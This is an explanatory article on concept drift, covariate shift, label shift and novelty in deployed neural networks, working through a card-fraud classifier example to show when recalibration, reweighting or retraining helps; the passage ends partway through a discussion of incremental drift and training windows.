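# Concept drift, nonstationarity and novelty in deployed neural networks: how they differ and when each calls for retraining

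## What a trained network assumes about the data it will meet

Concept drift, nonstationarity and novelty are ways the data a neural network receives in use can differ from its training data. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In supervised learning, engineers set the weights using past examples with known answers, such as card payments that a bank has confirmed as fraudulent or legitimate. They then deploy the network, which means using it on new cases whose answers are not yet known. Its error rate on those cases depends on how closely they resemble the examples. When new cases no longer resemble the examples closely, someone has to decide whether to retrain the network, and the right decision depends on what has changed.

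### Fitting a network and testing it

Each example pairs an input X, such as the amount, time and place of a payment, with an answer Y, called its label. If the labels come from a fixed list, the entries on the list are called classes and the network is a classifier. A loss function assigns a number to each mistake. The simplest, zero-one loss, is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, but different kinds of mistake are rarely equally serious. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, gives the example of a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner. A missed fire means losing the house, while a false alarm costs 2,000 kroner for the fire brigade.

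Training is a search for weights that make the average loss over the n training examples small:

average training loss = (1/n) × Σ loss(h(Xᵢ), Yᵢ)

Here h is the function that the network computes, and training searches for weights that make its average loss small. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes this search as a loop. The program takes a small batch of examples, computes the average loss on it, and works out the gradient, which is the direction of weight change that would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the weights a small step the opposite way and repeats with the next batch, usually passing through the whole training set several times. The zero-one loss gives no usable gradient, because a slight change of weights usually doesn't change it. Classifiers therefore normally train on a smooth substitute, cross-entropy, which grows as the probability assigned to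 the correct class falls. The trained network outputs a probability for every class, and its answer is the class with the highest probability.

The engineers, though, want a low expected loss, meaning the average loss over all the cases that could arrive, most of which nobody has collected. The training loss is a biased estimate of the expected loss because it is computed on the same examples that determined the weights. Seldin gives an extreme case, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example. Its training error is zero however badly it does on new cases, because the nearest example to each training input is that input itself.

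Engineers hold some examples back from training as a test set. If the network has had no contact with these examples, each one is like a toss of a biased coin whose probability of landing "wrong" is the true error rate, so the share of wrong answers is an unbiased estimate of that rate. *Dive into Deep Learning* calculates that the standard deviation of this estimate is at most √(0.25/n) for n examples. With 2,500 examples, one standard deviation is at most 0.01. With 10,000, two standard deviations are at most 0.01, which gives roughly 95% confidence that the estimate is within 0.01 of the true rate. Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that holds for samples of any finite size, raises the requirement to about 15,000. The guarantee no longer holds once people choose between networks by their test scores, because the chosen network then depends on the test set.

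### The stationarity assumption

A network's test score estimates its expected loss under the joint distribution P(X,Y) that the test examples came from. This distribution gives the probability of every combination of input and answer, such as how often a certain kind of payment occurs and is fraudulent, and how often it occurs and is legitimate. The network's error in deployment is its expected loss under the joint distribution in deployment. The two losses are equal if the distributions are the same, but otherwise they can match only by coincidence. A larger test set doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the loss under the test distribution.

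*Dive into Deep Learning* gives an example of this from self-driving cars, in which a company trained a roadside detector partly on synthetic images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with one texture and the detector had learned to rely on it. The same book describes an extreme case in which a classifier separates cats from dogs, and one day all the labels swap while the stream of pictures stays the same. A network with a test error of 2% would then have an error of 98%, and the change would be impossible to detect from the pictures alone.

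The stationarity assumption is that deployment data come from the same joint distribution of inputs and answers as the training data. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, describe this as the classical setup of machine learning, with one distribution for training, testing and application. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) likens it to the stationarity assumption behind randomised controlled trials. Statisticians also use "stationary" in a stricter sense to describe random processes, and authors disagree over whether nonstationarity in that sense is the same as concept drift.

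Textbooks usually state the assumption as independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) data. It helps to consider independence and identical distribution separately, and to add a condition about classes that often goes unstated.

*Identical distribution* means that every example, whether in training, testing or deployment, follows the same P(X,Y). Deployment can itself break this condition. Seldin describes a system that predicts congestion on a network link. If operators reroute traffic because of its predictions, the predictions stop being true. The usual way of making a test set can also hide the fact that the condition fails. Shuffling several years of data before splitting them gives the training and test sets the same mixture of years, even if next year's data will look different. For time-ordered data such as product reviews, Seldin suggests training on earlier examples and testing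 on later ones to get some idea of how much changes with time.

*Independence* means that one example carries no information about which example comes next. A thousand payments by one thief with one stolen card give far less information than a thousand separate examples. Dependence causes a different problem from a change of distribution. According to Seldin, the average loss on dependent data may approach the expected loss more slowly than the theory predicts, or never reach it. The score is then less trustworthy than its sample size suggests, even if the distribution has not changed.

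*A fixed set of classes* means that every case in deployment belongs to a class that was present in training. *Open Horizons* (Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues, 2025) calls this the closed-world assumption and illustrates it with CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten classes, from airplane to truck. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) describes the same condition in the automated sorting of plankton images, where it is called closed-set recognition. The assumption follows from identical distribution, since the joint distribution changes if a class that had zero probability in training has a positive probability in deployment. It deserves separate treatment because a classifier has one output per class and the probabilities over those outputs sum to one, so a network trained on CIFAR-10 assigns even a picture of a bicycle to one of its ten classes. Retraining the same outputs on newer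 data will not add an eleventh class.

### A fraud classifier in numbers

A small example makes the rest easier to follow. A fraud classifier receives payments of two types. Type A makes up 80% of payments and type B the other 20%. The probability of fraud is 0.1 for type A and 0.6 for type B. Multiplying these out gives the whole joint distribution:

| | Fraud | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
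| Type A | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Type B | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The best classifier picks the more likely answer for each type of payment, which is "legitimate" for A and "fraud" for B. It is wrong on the fraudulent A payments (0.08) and the legitimate B payments (0.08), so its error is 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16. Answering "legitimate" every time would give an error of 0.20.

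Training on these inputs cannot bring the error rate below 0.16, because the classifier receives the same values for any two payments of the same type, even when one is a fraud and the other is not. Only a further input could distinguish them. On a test set of 10,000 independent payments, the measured error rate would fall between about 0.153 and 0.167 in 95 cases out of 100. The same range would apply to next month's error rate if the table above still described next month's payments.

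### Two ways to split the joint distribution

Any joint distribution splits into two factors, and it does so in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

The bar in P(Y|X) means "given". P(X) is the mix of inputs, here 80% type A and 20% type B. P(Y|X) is the rule linking inputs to answers, here the fraud rates of 0.1 for A and 0.6 for B. In the other split, P(Y) is the class proportions, 20% fraud and 80% legitimate, and P(X|Y) is the mix of inputs within each class, with type A making up 40% of frauds and 90% of legitimate payments. Both splits give the table's share of fraudulent type A payments, since 0.80 × 0.1 and 0.20 × 0.4 both equal 0.08.

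Both splits are algebraically valid, but the direction of causation may make one more useful. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, use P(X)P(Y|X) where the inputs determine the class and P(Y)P(X|Y) where the class determines the inputs. Their example of the second is medical diagnosis, since a disease produces its symptoms. They put card fraud in the first group, arguing that the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. But one could equally say that the theft of the card explains the odd purchases, so for fraud it seems safer to allow that either split may be useful.

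Each kind of change has its place among these factors.

| Kind of change | What changes | What stays the same | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y\|X) | virtual drift, data drift, population drift |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X\|Y) | prior probability shift |
| Concept drift | P(Y\|X) | nothing need stay; P(X) may or may not | real drift, actual drift, concept shift |
| Novelty | inputs or classes absent from training appear | the old inputs and classes may be unaffected | none standard |

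Novelty concerns both the list of classes and the support of a distribution, which is the set of inputs that have a real chance of occurring. Nonstationarity has no row because it is a property of a random process rather than a change in a particular factor. A process is nonstationary if its joint distributions change over time.

If frauds become more common but look the same as before, the probability of fraud rises for both type A and type B, by Bayes' theorem, P(Y|X) = P(X|Y)P(Y)/P(X). Label shift therefore usually changes P(Y|X) too, which is why *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) lists a change in class proportions among the possible causes of real drift. Such a case counts here as label shift, because the new proportions account for the whole change in P(Y|X). Concept drift here means a change in P(Y|X) that class proportions cannot explain.

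### Conflicting names

Other papers use these terms in different senses, and they differ most over "concept drift". In *Learning under Concept Drift*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020) apply it to any change in the joint distribution, including covariate shift. They knew of the narrower terminology but chose the broad sense because a growing number of publications used it. Khan and Sadaoui (2026) and *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) still use the broad sense. Other recent work uses the narrow sense, a change in P(Y|X). *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) does this and uses "distribution shift" as the umbrella term. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) uses a still narrower definition, which also requires P(X) to stay unchanged.

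The narrower terms are also used inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one definition of covariate shift under which P(Y|X) changes, although most authors say it must not. *CaDrift* (2026) uses "distributional shift" to mean only real drift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates label shift with the arrival of a new class, which is novelty under the definitions in the table above. Even when definitions are agreed, examples can be questionable. Khan and Sadaoui give holiday spending as an example of real drift and fraudsters' new tactics as an example of virtual drift. The reverse seems at least as natural, because holidays change which payments arrive and new tactics change which payments are fraudulent.

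The definition of concept drift matters because different kinds of change call for different remedies. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, prescribes retraining when P(Y|X) has changed, and reweighting or recalibration when only P(X) has. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) allows that a change in P(X) alone may need no handling. Someone who reads that concept drift calls for retraining, and takes the term in its broad sense, will retrain in cases where these sources would not recommend it.

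From here on, "distribution shift" means any difference between the joint distribution in training and the one in deployment, and "concept drift" means only a change over time in P(Y|X).

### Five possible responses

"Retraining" is almost as loose a word as "drift", and people use it for anything from a small correction to a new system. Five responses need separate names:

- Leaving the model alone: the weights and the output probabilities stay as they are.
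- Recalibration: correcting the output probabilities without changing what the network has learned about the inputs.
- Retraining: fitting the weights again on newer data, with the same inputs, outputs and learning method.
- Rebuilding: changing the inputs, the set of classes, the labelling scheme or the architecture, and then training.
- Algorithm replacement: changing the learning method itself, for example from a model frozen between trainings to one that updates continually.

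Recalibration and retraining are the easiest to confuse. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, distinguish them by their effect on the model's ranking of cases from least to most risky. Recalibration keeps that ranking and adjusts the probabilities attached to it, while retraining can change both.

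## Changes in the inputs or class proportions while the rule stays the same

The fraud classifier's error rate of 0.16 holds for only one mix of payments. Covariate shift can nearly double the error rate even though the classifier remains the best possible. Under label shift, a short calculation on the network's outputs can often replace retraining. Both cases are more complicated for real networks, which learn from a limited number of examples and rarely learn equally well for every kind of input.

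### Covariate shift in the fraud example

With "old" for the training distribution and "new" for the one in deployment, covariate shift means

P_new(X) ≠ P_old(X), while P_new(Y|X) = P_old(Y|X)

Suppose type B grows from 20% to 70% of payments, while the fraud rates stay at 0.1 for type A and 0.6 for type B. The classifier still labels every type A payment legitimate and every type B payment fraud. Missed type A frauds now make up 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.03 of payments, and false alarms on type B make up 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.28. The error therefore rises from 0.16 to 0.31.

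The error rate rose because type B payments are harder to judge and there are now more of them. The classifier still gives the best answer for each payment type, since most type B payments are still fraudulent and most type A payments are still legitimate. No classifier that receives only the payment type can have an error rate below 0.31. Retraining on a million new payments would produce the same two answers, and recalibration would not help either, because the probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6 are still accurate. As before, only rebuilding the classifier with another input could lower the error rate.

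### Label shift and the correction for it

Label shift exchanges the roles of X and Y:

P_new(Y) ≠ P_old(Y), while P_new(X|Y) = P_old(X|Y)

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a classifier that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. In its training data, collected in August, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. In January it diagnoses pneumonia in 5% of patients. An outbreak changes how many people are ill, but presumably not how an infected lung looks on an X-ray. Because the classifier learned from data in which the disease was rare, Lipton and colleagues suspect that it misses doubtful cases and that the true rate is above 5%.

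In the fraud example, let the fraud rate fall from 20% to 2%. Type A still makes up 40% of frauds and 90% of legitimate payments, which gives a new joint distribution:

| | Fraud | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0.008 | 0.882 | 0.890 |
| Type B | 0.012 | 0.098 | 0.110 |
| Total | 0.020 | 0.980 | 1.000 |

The probability that a type B payment is fraudulent has dropped from 0.6 to 0.012/0.110, or about 0.11. The old classifier still flags every type B payment, so it misclassifies 0.008 + 0.098 = 10.6% of all payments.

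Bayes' theorem gives the correction. Applied to the old data and then to the new, it reads:

P_old(y|x) = P(x|y) P_old(y) / P_old(x)

P_new(y|x) = P(x|y) P_new(y) / P_new(x)

P(x|y) is the same in both lines, so it disappears when the lower line is divided by the upper:

P_new(y|x) = P_old(y|x) × [P_new(y)/P_old(y)] × [P_old(x)/P_new(x)]

The last factor is the same for every class, and the requirement that the new probabilities sum to one determines it. With w(y) = P_new(y)/P_old(y), the ratio of new to old class rates, the result is

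P_new(y|x) = w(y) P_old(y|x) / Σⱼ w(j) P_old(j|x)

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) derives the same formula. Its appendix states that P(Y|X) is unchanged, but the argument requires P(X|Y) to be unchanged.

For the bank, w is 0.02/0.20 = 0.1 for fraud and 0.98/0.80 = 1.225 for legitimate payments. For a type B payment, multiplying the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 by these values gives 0.06 and 0.49, so the corrected probability of fraud is 0.06/0.55, again about 0.11. For type A it falls from 0.1 to about 0.009. Both types now get the answer "legitimate", and the error drops from 10.6% to 2.0% without changing the network's weights. The correction multiplies the odds of fraud by the same number for every payment, so it keeps their ranking, as recalibration does.

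The corrected classifier achieves its 2.0% error by flagging nothing, whereas the old one caught 60% of frauds. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect on images. Under extreme label shift, the correction raised accuracy slightly but markedly lowered the average recall, the share of each class's members that the classifier finds, averaged over the classes. Under milder shifts it made no significant difference to accuracy. The bank gains more from the corrected probabilities than from the corrected answers, because it can weigh the probabilities against costs. At a probability of 0.11, flagging type B payments is worthwhile if a missed fraud costs more than about eight times as much as a false alarm. Using the outdated probability of 0.6, the bank would have flagged them if a missed fraud cost more than two-thirds as much as a false alarm.

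### Estimating the new class rates without labels

The correction requires the new class rates, and the bank may not learn for weeks which payments were fraudulent. Lipton and colleagues estimate the rates from the classifier's answers alone. They start from its confusion matrix, a table of how often it gives each answer for each true class, computed on old labelled data. If each class looks the same as before, the classifier will flag the same share of frauds as before, 60%, and the same share of legitimate payments, 10%. With π for the unknown fraud rate,

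share of payments flagged = 0.6π + 0.1(1 − π)

The classifier flags 11% of new payments, and from this the bank solves for the fraud rate, π = 0.02. If the bank had used the flagged share as the fraud rate, it would have overestimated fraud by a factor of more than five.

With k classes there are k such equations, and the solution is w = C⁻¹μ. Here C holds the old frequency of each combination of answer and true class, and μ holds the share of each answer in the new data. The classifier can be inaccurate or badly calibrated, but the method has three conditions. The shift must be a label shift, every class in the new data must have occurred in training, and C must be invertible, which fails if the classifier cannot distinguish two of the classes. Lipton and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the squared error of the estimated w is at most a constant times

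(1/σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

for n old labelled examples and m new unlabelled ones. The number σ is the smallest singular value of C, and it approaches zero as two classes become hard to tell apart.

With 1,000 new payments, the flagged share is uncertain by about 2 percentage points (two standard deviations). Dividing by 0.6 − 0.1 doubles that to about 4 points, so the estimated fraud rate could be negative. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero. They also recommend correcting only when a shift has probably occurred, since a noisy correction can damage a classifier that didn't need one.

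*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares this method with two alternatives, RLLS and expectation-maximisation. RLLS adds a penalty that pulls the estimated w towards 1, the value for no shift. Expectation-maximisation corrects every output with the formula above, averages the results to get new class rates, and repeats until the rates settle. Zhang and colleagues propose another method, LEIP, which counts the classes among the most confident predictions and then corrects the remaining cases one at a time, updating the count after each.

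They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 validation examples. Under moderate shift, and with one of the better calibration methods, the mean squared error of w was 0.00057 for LEIP, 0.00123 for expectation-maximisation and 0.00147 for RLLS. Under extreme shift and without calibration, RLLS had the lowest error, at 0.0053, compared with 0.0126 for LEIP and 0.0141 for expectation-maximisation. Using the confusion matrix, as RLLS does, therefore seems safer when the network has not been calibrated. All these methods assume that no unseen class appears. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) presents a way to estimate class proportions when one does, but it relies on a statistical model of how the classes differ.

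More basically, the bank may not know which kind of shift it faces. In the example, label shift reduced type B from 20% of payments to 11%. Covariate shift could reduce it by the same amount, but type B payments would then still be fraudulent 60% of the time, and the overall fraud rate would be 15.5% instead of 2%. If the bank applied the label-shift correction in that case, it would stop flagging payments that are mostly fraudulent. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for classifiers that output sets of possible classes. If the shift can take any form, old labels and new inputs do not determine how the classifier's scores are distributed within each class, but a sample of new labels does. Labelling 20 new type B payments would leave little doubt about which shift had occurred, since about two would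 be fraudulent under label shift and about twelve under covariate shift.

### Why covariate shift still damages real networks

The fraud classifier still worked under covariate shift because it had already learned to classify both types of payment correctly. A real network may have learned to handle some inputs badly, and testing it on the old mix of inputs may not reveal this.

Suppose type B had made up only 0.1% of the training payments, or ten of 10,000 examples. With a fraud rate of 0.6, there is about a one in six chance that most of those ten were legitimate, in which case the network would probably learn to let type B through. On the old mix, this mistake adds 0.0002 to the error, too little for an ordinary test to reveal. Once type B makes up 70% of payments, the same mistake adds 0.14, raising the error from 0.31 to 0.45.

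A network can also be too simple to represent the rule everywhere, in which case training favours the most common inputs. In an extreme case, a classifier cannot tell A from B and has to give every payment the same answer. On the old mix, with 20% fraud, its best answer is "legitimate". If type B grows to 90% of payments, the fraud rate rises to 0.10 × 0.1 + 0.90 × 0.6 = 0.55, and the best answer becomes "fraud", even though P(Y|X) has not changed.

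Shortcuts cause errors even in large networks. A shortcut is a feature that happens to predict the answer in the training data, like the single roadside texture in the game engine's images. In deployment, the correct answer for a whole image stays the same, but the shortcut no longer predicts it. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, studied this with photographs of faces in which hair colour was correlated with sex. A network trained to recognise blonde hair could rely partly on sex. The rarest of the four combinations of hair colour and sex had 33 training images and the most common had 1,446, while all four were equally common in the test set.

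Finally, new inputs may lie outside the support of the training data. Liu, Robertson and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents*, imagine a tiger appearing after a system has learned the class "animal" from dogs and chickens. The label "animal" still fits, so this can count as covariate shift, but it is also novelty because nothing in training resembled a tiger.

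### Importance weighting

Importance weighting adapts training to a new mix of inputs without new labels. It multiplies the loss on each old example by the factor by which inputs of that kind have become more common:

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

weighted training loss = (1/n) × Σ w(Xᵢ) loss(h(Xᵢ), Yᵢ)

For a fixed classifier, the expected loss on new data equals the expected loss on old data weighted by w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x). When type B grows from 20% to 70% of payments, the weights are 0.30/0.80 = 0.375 for type A and 0.70/0.20 = 3.5 for type B. Misclassified payments of each type made up 0.08 of all old payments, so the new error rate is 0.08 × 0.375 + 0.08 × 3.5 = 0.31. The bank could have calculated this rate from old labels and a count of new payments by type.

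The method's main drawback is higher variance, because a few heavily weighted examples can dominate the average. A common way to measure this effect is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision. With these weights, 10,000 old payments have an effective sample size of about 3,900. If type B had been 1% of old payments, its weight would be 70 and the effective sample size would be about 200. If type B had been absent, the weight formula would divide by zero, and there would be no type B examples to weight. The method therefore works only if the supports overlap, meaning that every input in the new data had a real chance of occurring in the old.

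Irrelevant features add variance too. If customers switch to a new phone model that has no bearing on fraud, the ratio P_new(x)/P_old(x) changes although the prediction problem doesn't. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) first learn a short summary of the input that keeps what matters for the answer, then compute the weights from that summary. In their error bound, the length of the summary d replaces the number of input features p, so the error shrinks with n as n^(−β/(2β+d)) instead of n^(−β/(2β+p)), where β measures the smoothness of the functions being learned. With β = 1, halving the bound takes about four million times as much data for 20 features, but only 32 times as much for a summary of length 3. This assumes that the summary loses nothing relevant. Across six datasets, the method had the highest mean accuracy of the four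 variants they compared.

Weighting may also be unnecessary. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that if the family of models contains the true rule, ordinary training on old data is optimal up to a constant factor. No other use of the same data does substantially better in the worst case. The excess loss is of order

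Tr(I_new I_old⁻¹) / n

where the matrices I_new and I_old, called Fisher information, measure how much the new and old inputs reveal about each parameter. The loss is large if the new inputs depend on parameters about which the old ones revealed little. If no model in the family matches the true rule, as with the one-answer classifier, weighting can win. Ge and colleagues argue that large networks are flexible enough to contain the true rule approximately. That is plausible, but their proof covers models with a fixed set of parameters under conditions that deep networks may not meet, and they cite a result for a more flexible family in which unweighted training is not optimal.

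### Why the weights lose their effect in deep networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found a different problem, that the effect of weighting can fade as training continues. They trained an image network on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs from CIFAR-10, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the share of images that the network labelled as dogs followed the weights. After 1,000 passes through the data, it no longer did. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point.

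A small model will make some mistakes on the training data, and the importance weights influence which ones. A large network can fit every training example, so this trade-off disappears. Wang and colleagues explain the effect on a linear classifier by noting that giving an example a weight of 3 amounts to including it three times. Long training with cross-entropy moves the boundary between two separable classes towards the position farthest from the nearest examples on either side, and duplicates don't change that position. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) developed a formal theory of the effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

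Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved a similar result for squared-error loss. In a linear model with more parameters than examples, every training step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. Only one set of parameter values reachable this way fits all the examples, so training ends there however the examples are weighted. Very wide networks behave almost the same way. Byrd and Lipton tested only class weights, but this proof also covers weights that depend on the input. Direct experiments on input weights are scarcer. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, ran one, but every network scored about 50.3% on a two-class task. That is no better than guessing, so the experiment gives no evidence either way.

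Later work has found several ways to preserve the effect:

- *Stopping early.* Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on two digit classes with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights it learned to tell the rare classes apart only at step 183, whereas with weights it had learned all the distinctions by about step 70. Their simplified model predicts no difference at the end of training. Early stopping is often normal practice anyway. Byrd and Lipton needed over 100 passes for the most extreme weights to lose their effect in the language model BERT, which people usually fine-tune for three or four.
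- *Penalising large weights in the network.* Byrd and Lipton found that this restored part of the effect, while dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. According to Zhai and colleagues, a penalty helps only if it is strong enough to make the fit to the training data clearly worse.
- *Changing the loss function.* Wang and colleagues blame the way cross-entropy shrinks exponentially as an example moves farther onto the correct side of the boundary. A loss that shrinks more slowly made the weights count again and raised test accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy. The exponential shape can't be the whole explanation, though, since the weights also stop mattering under squared error.
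- *Removing examples.* Byrd and Lipton found that discarding part of one class did change the network's answers, even after long training. Wang and colleagues also found this a strong baseline. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) finds that it can lower the error on the worst class, though at a cost.

### When retraining helps

Under covariate shift, retraining helps if the network gives wrong answers for inputs that have become common and new labelled examples of those inputs are available, as with the rare type B payments, the shortcut and the tiger. A network too simple for the rule can also benefit, even from retraining on reweighted old examples. A higher overall error rate doesn't show that retraining would help, since the original fraud classifier's error nearly doubled when there was nothing to improve. The error within each type isn't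 enough either, because a constant error of 0.4 on type B is the best possible, while a constant error of 0.6 means that the classifier has been giving the wrong answer all along. The direct test is to train a second network with the new examples included and compare the two on recent labelled cases that neither was trained on.

Label shift calls for trying the correction formula before retraining, because a perfectly retrained network would produce the same probabilities. Retraining helps if the network never learned to recognise a class that used to be rare, or if its probabilities are too inaccurate to correct. Even then, the old examples remain valid because each class still looks the same. A bank that discarded them and retrained on 10,000 new payments would have about 200 frauds to learn from, whereas 10,000 old payments contained about 2,000.

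## Concept drift: changes in the rule that links inputs to answers

Under concept drift, P(Y|X) changes over time, so the best answer for a payment last year may be wrong for an identical payment today. Old labelled payments still give the right fraud rate for each payment type under covariate shift, and the right mix of types within each class under label shift. Under concept drift they may give neither, so training on them can make the network worse.

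### Where the term comes from

In early machine learning, a concept was a category that a program had to learn to recognise. Schlimmer and Granger (1986), in *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data*, gave the example of a fox that has to revise its idea of prey because rabbits' coats are brown in summer but not in winter. Another of their papers from that year, *Beyond Incremental Processing*, is subtitled "Tracking Concept Drift". Their program, STAGGER, processed labelled examples one at a time. Any wrong prediction could be noise (a chance exception to a rule that still held) or the first sign that the rule had changed.

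Schlimmer and Granger tested STAGGER on objects that varied in size, colour and shape. The target category was first "small and red", then "green or circular", then "medium or large". Each attribute had three possible values, giving 27 kinds of object, and the first change reversed the right answer for 16 of them. The program's accuracy fell after each change and then recovered. It recovered considerably more slowly when given more than four times as much training on each definition, because it kept counts from all the earlier examples.

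The terms "real" and "virtual" drift date from Widmer and Kubat's 1993 paper, *Effective Learning in Dynamic Environments by Explicit Context Tracking*, which used them to separate changes in the world from changes that exist only in the learner's model of it. Their example of real drift was fashion. Virtual drift could arise because the inputs left out something relevant or the training examples came in a skewed order. Their 1996 paper, *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, concentrated on the missing information, which they called hidden context.

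Later authors redefined both terms. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, list several incompatible meanings of "virtual drift". They use it to mean a change in P(X), and "real drift" to mean a change in P(Y|X). Their example of real drift is a reader of property news who is looking for a flat, buys one, and starts planning a holiday. The same articles keep arriving, but the relevant ones are now about holiday homes. Under these definitions, a change in an unrecorded variable usually counts as real drift because it alters P(Y|X) for the recorded inputs, though it would have counted as virtual under the 1993 definitions.

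Gama and colleagues formally define concept drift broadly, as any change in P(X,Y), although their survey deals mostly with real drift. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) use the same definition in *Characterizing Concept Drift* and call a change in P(Y|X) "class drift".

### When a changed rule calls for a different classifier

Gama and colleagues write that only changes affecting the prediction decision require adaptation. Two versions of the fraud example show what this guideline leaves out and what it gets right. In both, type A remains 80% of payments and the fraud rate for type B stays at 0.6, while the fraud rate for type A rises from 0.1.

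| P(fraud\|A) | Best answer for type A | Error of the old classifier | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (original) | legitimate | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | legitimate | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.7 | fraud | 0.64 | 0.32 |

If the rate rises to 0.7, the old classifier misses the frauds among type A payments and still raises false alarms on type B, so its error is 0.80 × 0.7 + 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.64, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from a coin toss. A classifier retrained on new labels flags type A as well, and its error is 0.80 × 0.3 + 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.32.

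Recalibration is a poor substitute here because type A is now riskier than type B, and recalibration keeps the old ranking. At best, it can give both types the overall fraud rate of 0.68. That would flag every payment and reduce the error to 0.32, but a bank that could check only some of the flagged payments would not know to start with type A.

If the rate rises only to 0.3, the old classifier's error is also 0.32, twice what it was, yet no classifier that receives only the payment type can do better, because most type A payments are still legitimate. Webb and colleagues cite an older argument that a model must be updated after a change in P(Y|X) to maintain its accuracy. Here no update could maintain it, because the task has become harder.

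The outdated probability of 0.1 does matter, though, when mistakes have different costs. At the true rate of 0.3, flagging type A payments is worthwhile if a missed fraud costs more than about 2.3 times as much as a false alarm. At the outdated rate of 0.1, the bank would flag them only if a missed fraud cost more than nine times as much. If a missed fraud actually costs five times as much, the best decision has changed from not flagging these payments to flagging them, and recalibration is enough to correct the bank's choice.

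Only the odds of fraud for type A have risen, so neither change is a label shift, which would multiply the odds by the same factor for both types. The mix of payments is unchanged, so monitoring the inputs without labels would not reveal either change.

### How the change unfolds, and how much old data to keep

The usual way to choose examples for retraining is to keep a window of the most recent ones. Widmer and Kubat explain that a narrow window holds too few examples to learn a stable rule, while a wide one holds too many that follow the old rule. Their FLORA programs adjusted the window during learning. One version measured accuracy over the last 20 examples and could drop the oldest fifth of the window if accuracy was below 70% and falling. It stopped enlarging the window when the rule appeared stable. The best width depends on how the drift unfolds over time, and Gama and colleagues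 distinguish four patterns.

**Abrupt drift** is a switch from one rule to another within a short time, as when a chemical plant replaces a sensor with one that has a different calibration. Old examples that contradict the new rule can then cause errors long after the switch if they stay in the training set. Suppose P(fraud|A) jumps from 0.1 to 0.7 and the bank retrains on all its data. The network will learn to flag type A only when the fraud rate among type A payments in the training set passes 0.5, which happens once more than two-thirds of them date from after the change. With 10,000 old type A payments, the bank would need more than 20,000 new ones. If it discarded the old ones, about 100 new ones would be enough, because an observed rate near 0.7 would then be about four standard errors above 0.5.

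It should keep the old type B payments, because their fraud rate has not changed. Webb and colleagues call this subconcept drift, a change in the rule for only part of the input space. They give a new form of fraud as an example.

**Incremental drift** moves through intermediate rules, as when a sensor slowly wears out. No date separates good examples from bad ones, so the bank has to weigh their age against their number. Suppose it estimates P(fraud|A) from the latest m type A payments while the true rate rises by r with each payment. The average payment in the window is m/2 payments old, so the estimate lags by about rm/2. Chance variation adds a variance of v/m, where v = p(1 − p) and p is the fraud rate. The expected squared error is therefore about

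r²m²/4 + v/m

which is smallest at m = (2v/r²)^(1/3). With 8,000 type A payments a month, a rate near 0.4 and a rise of 0.06 a month, the best window is about 2,000 payments, or a week. If the drift were eight times as fast, the best window would be a quarter as long. A network has to learn far more than one number and needs a longer window, but it faces the same trade-off.

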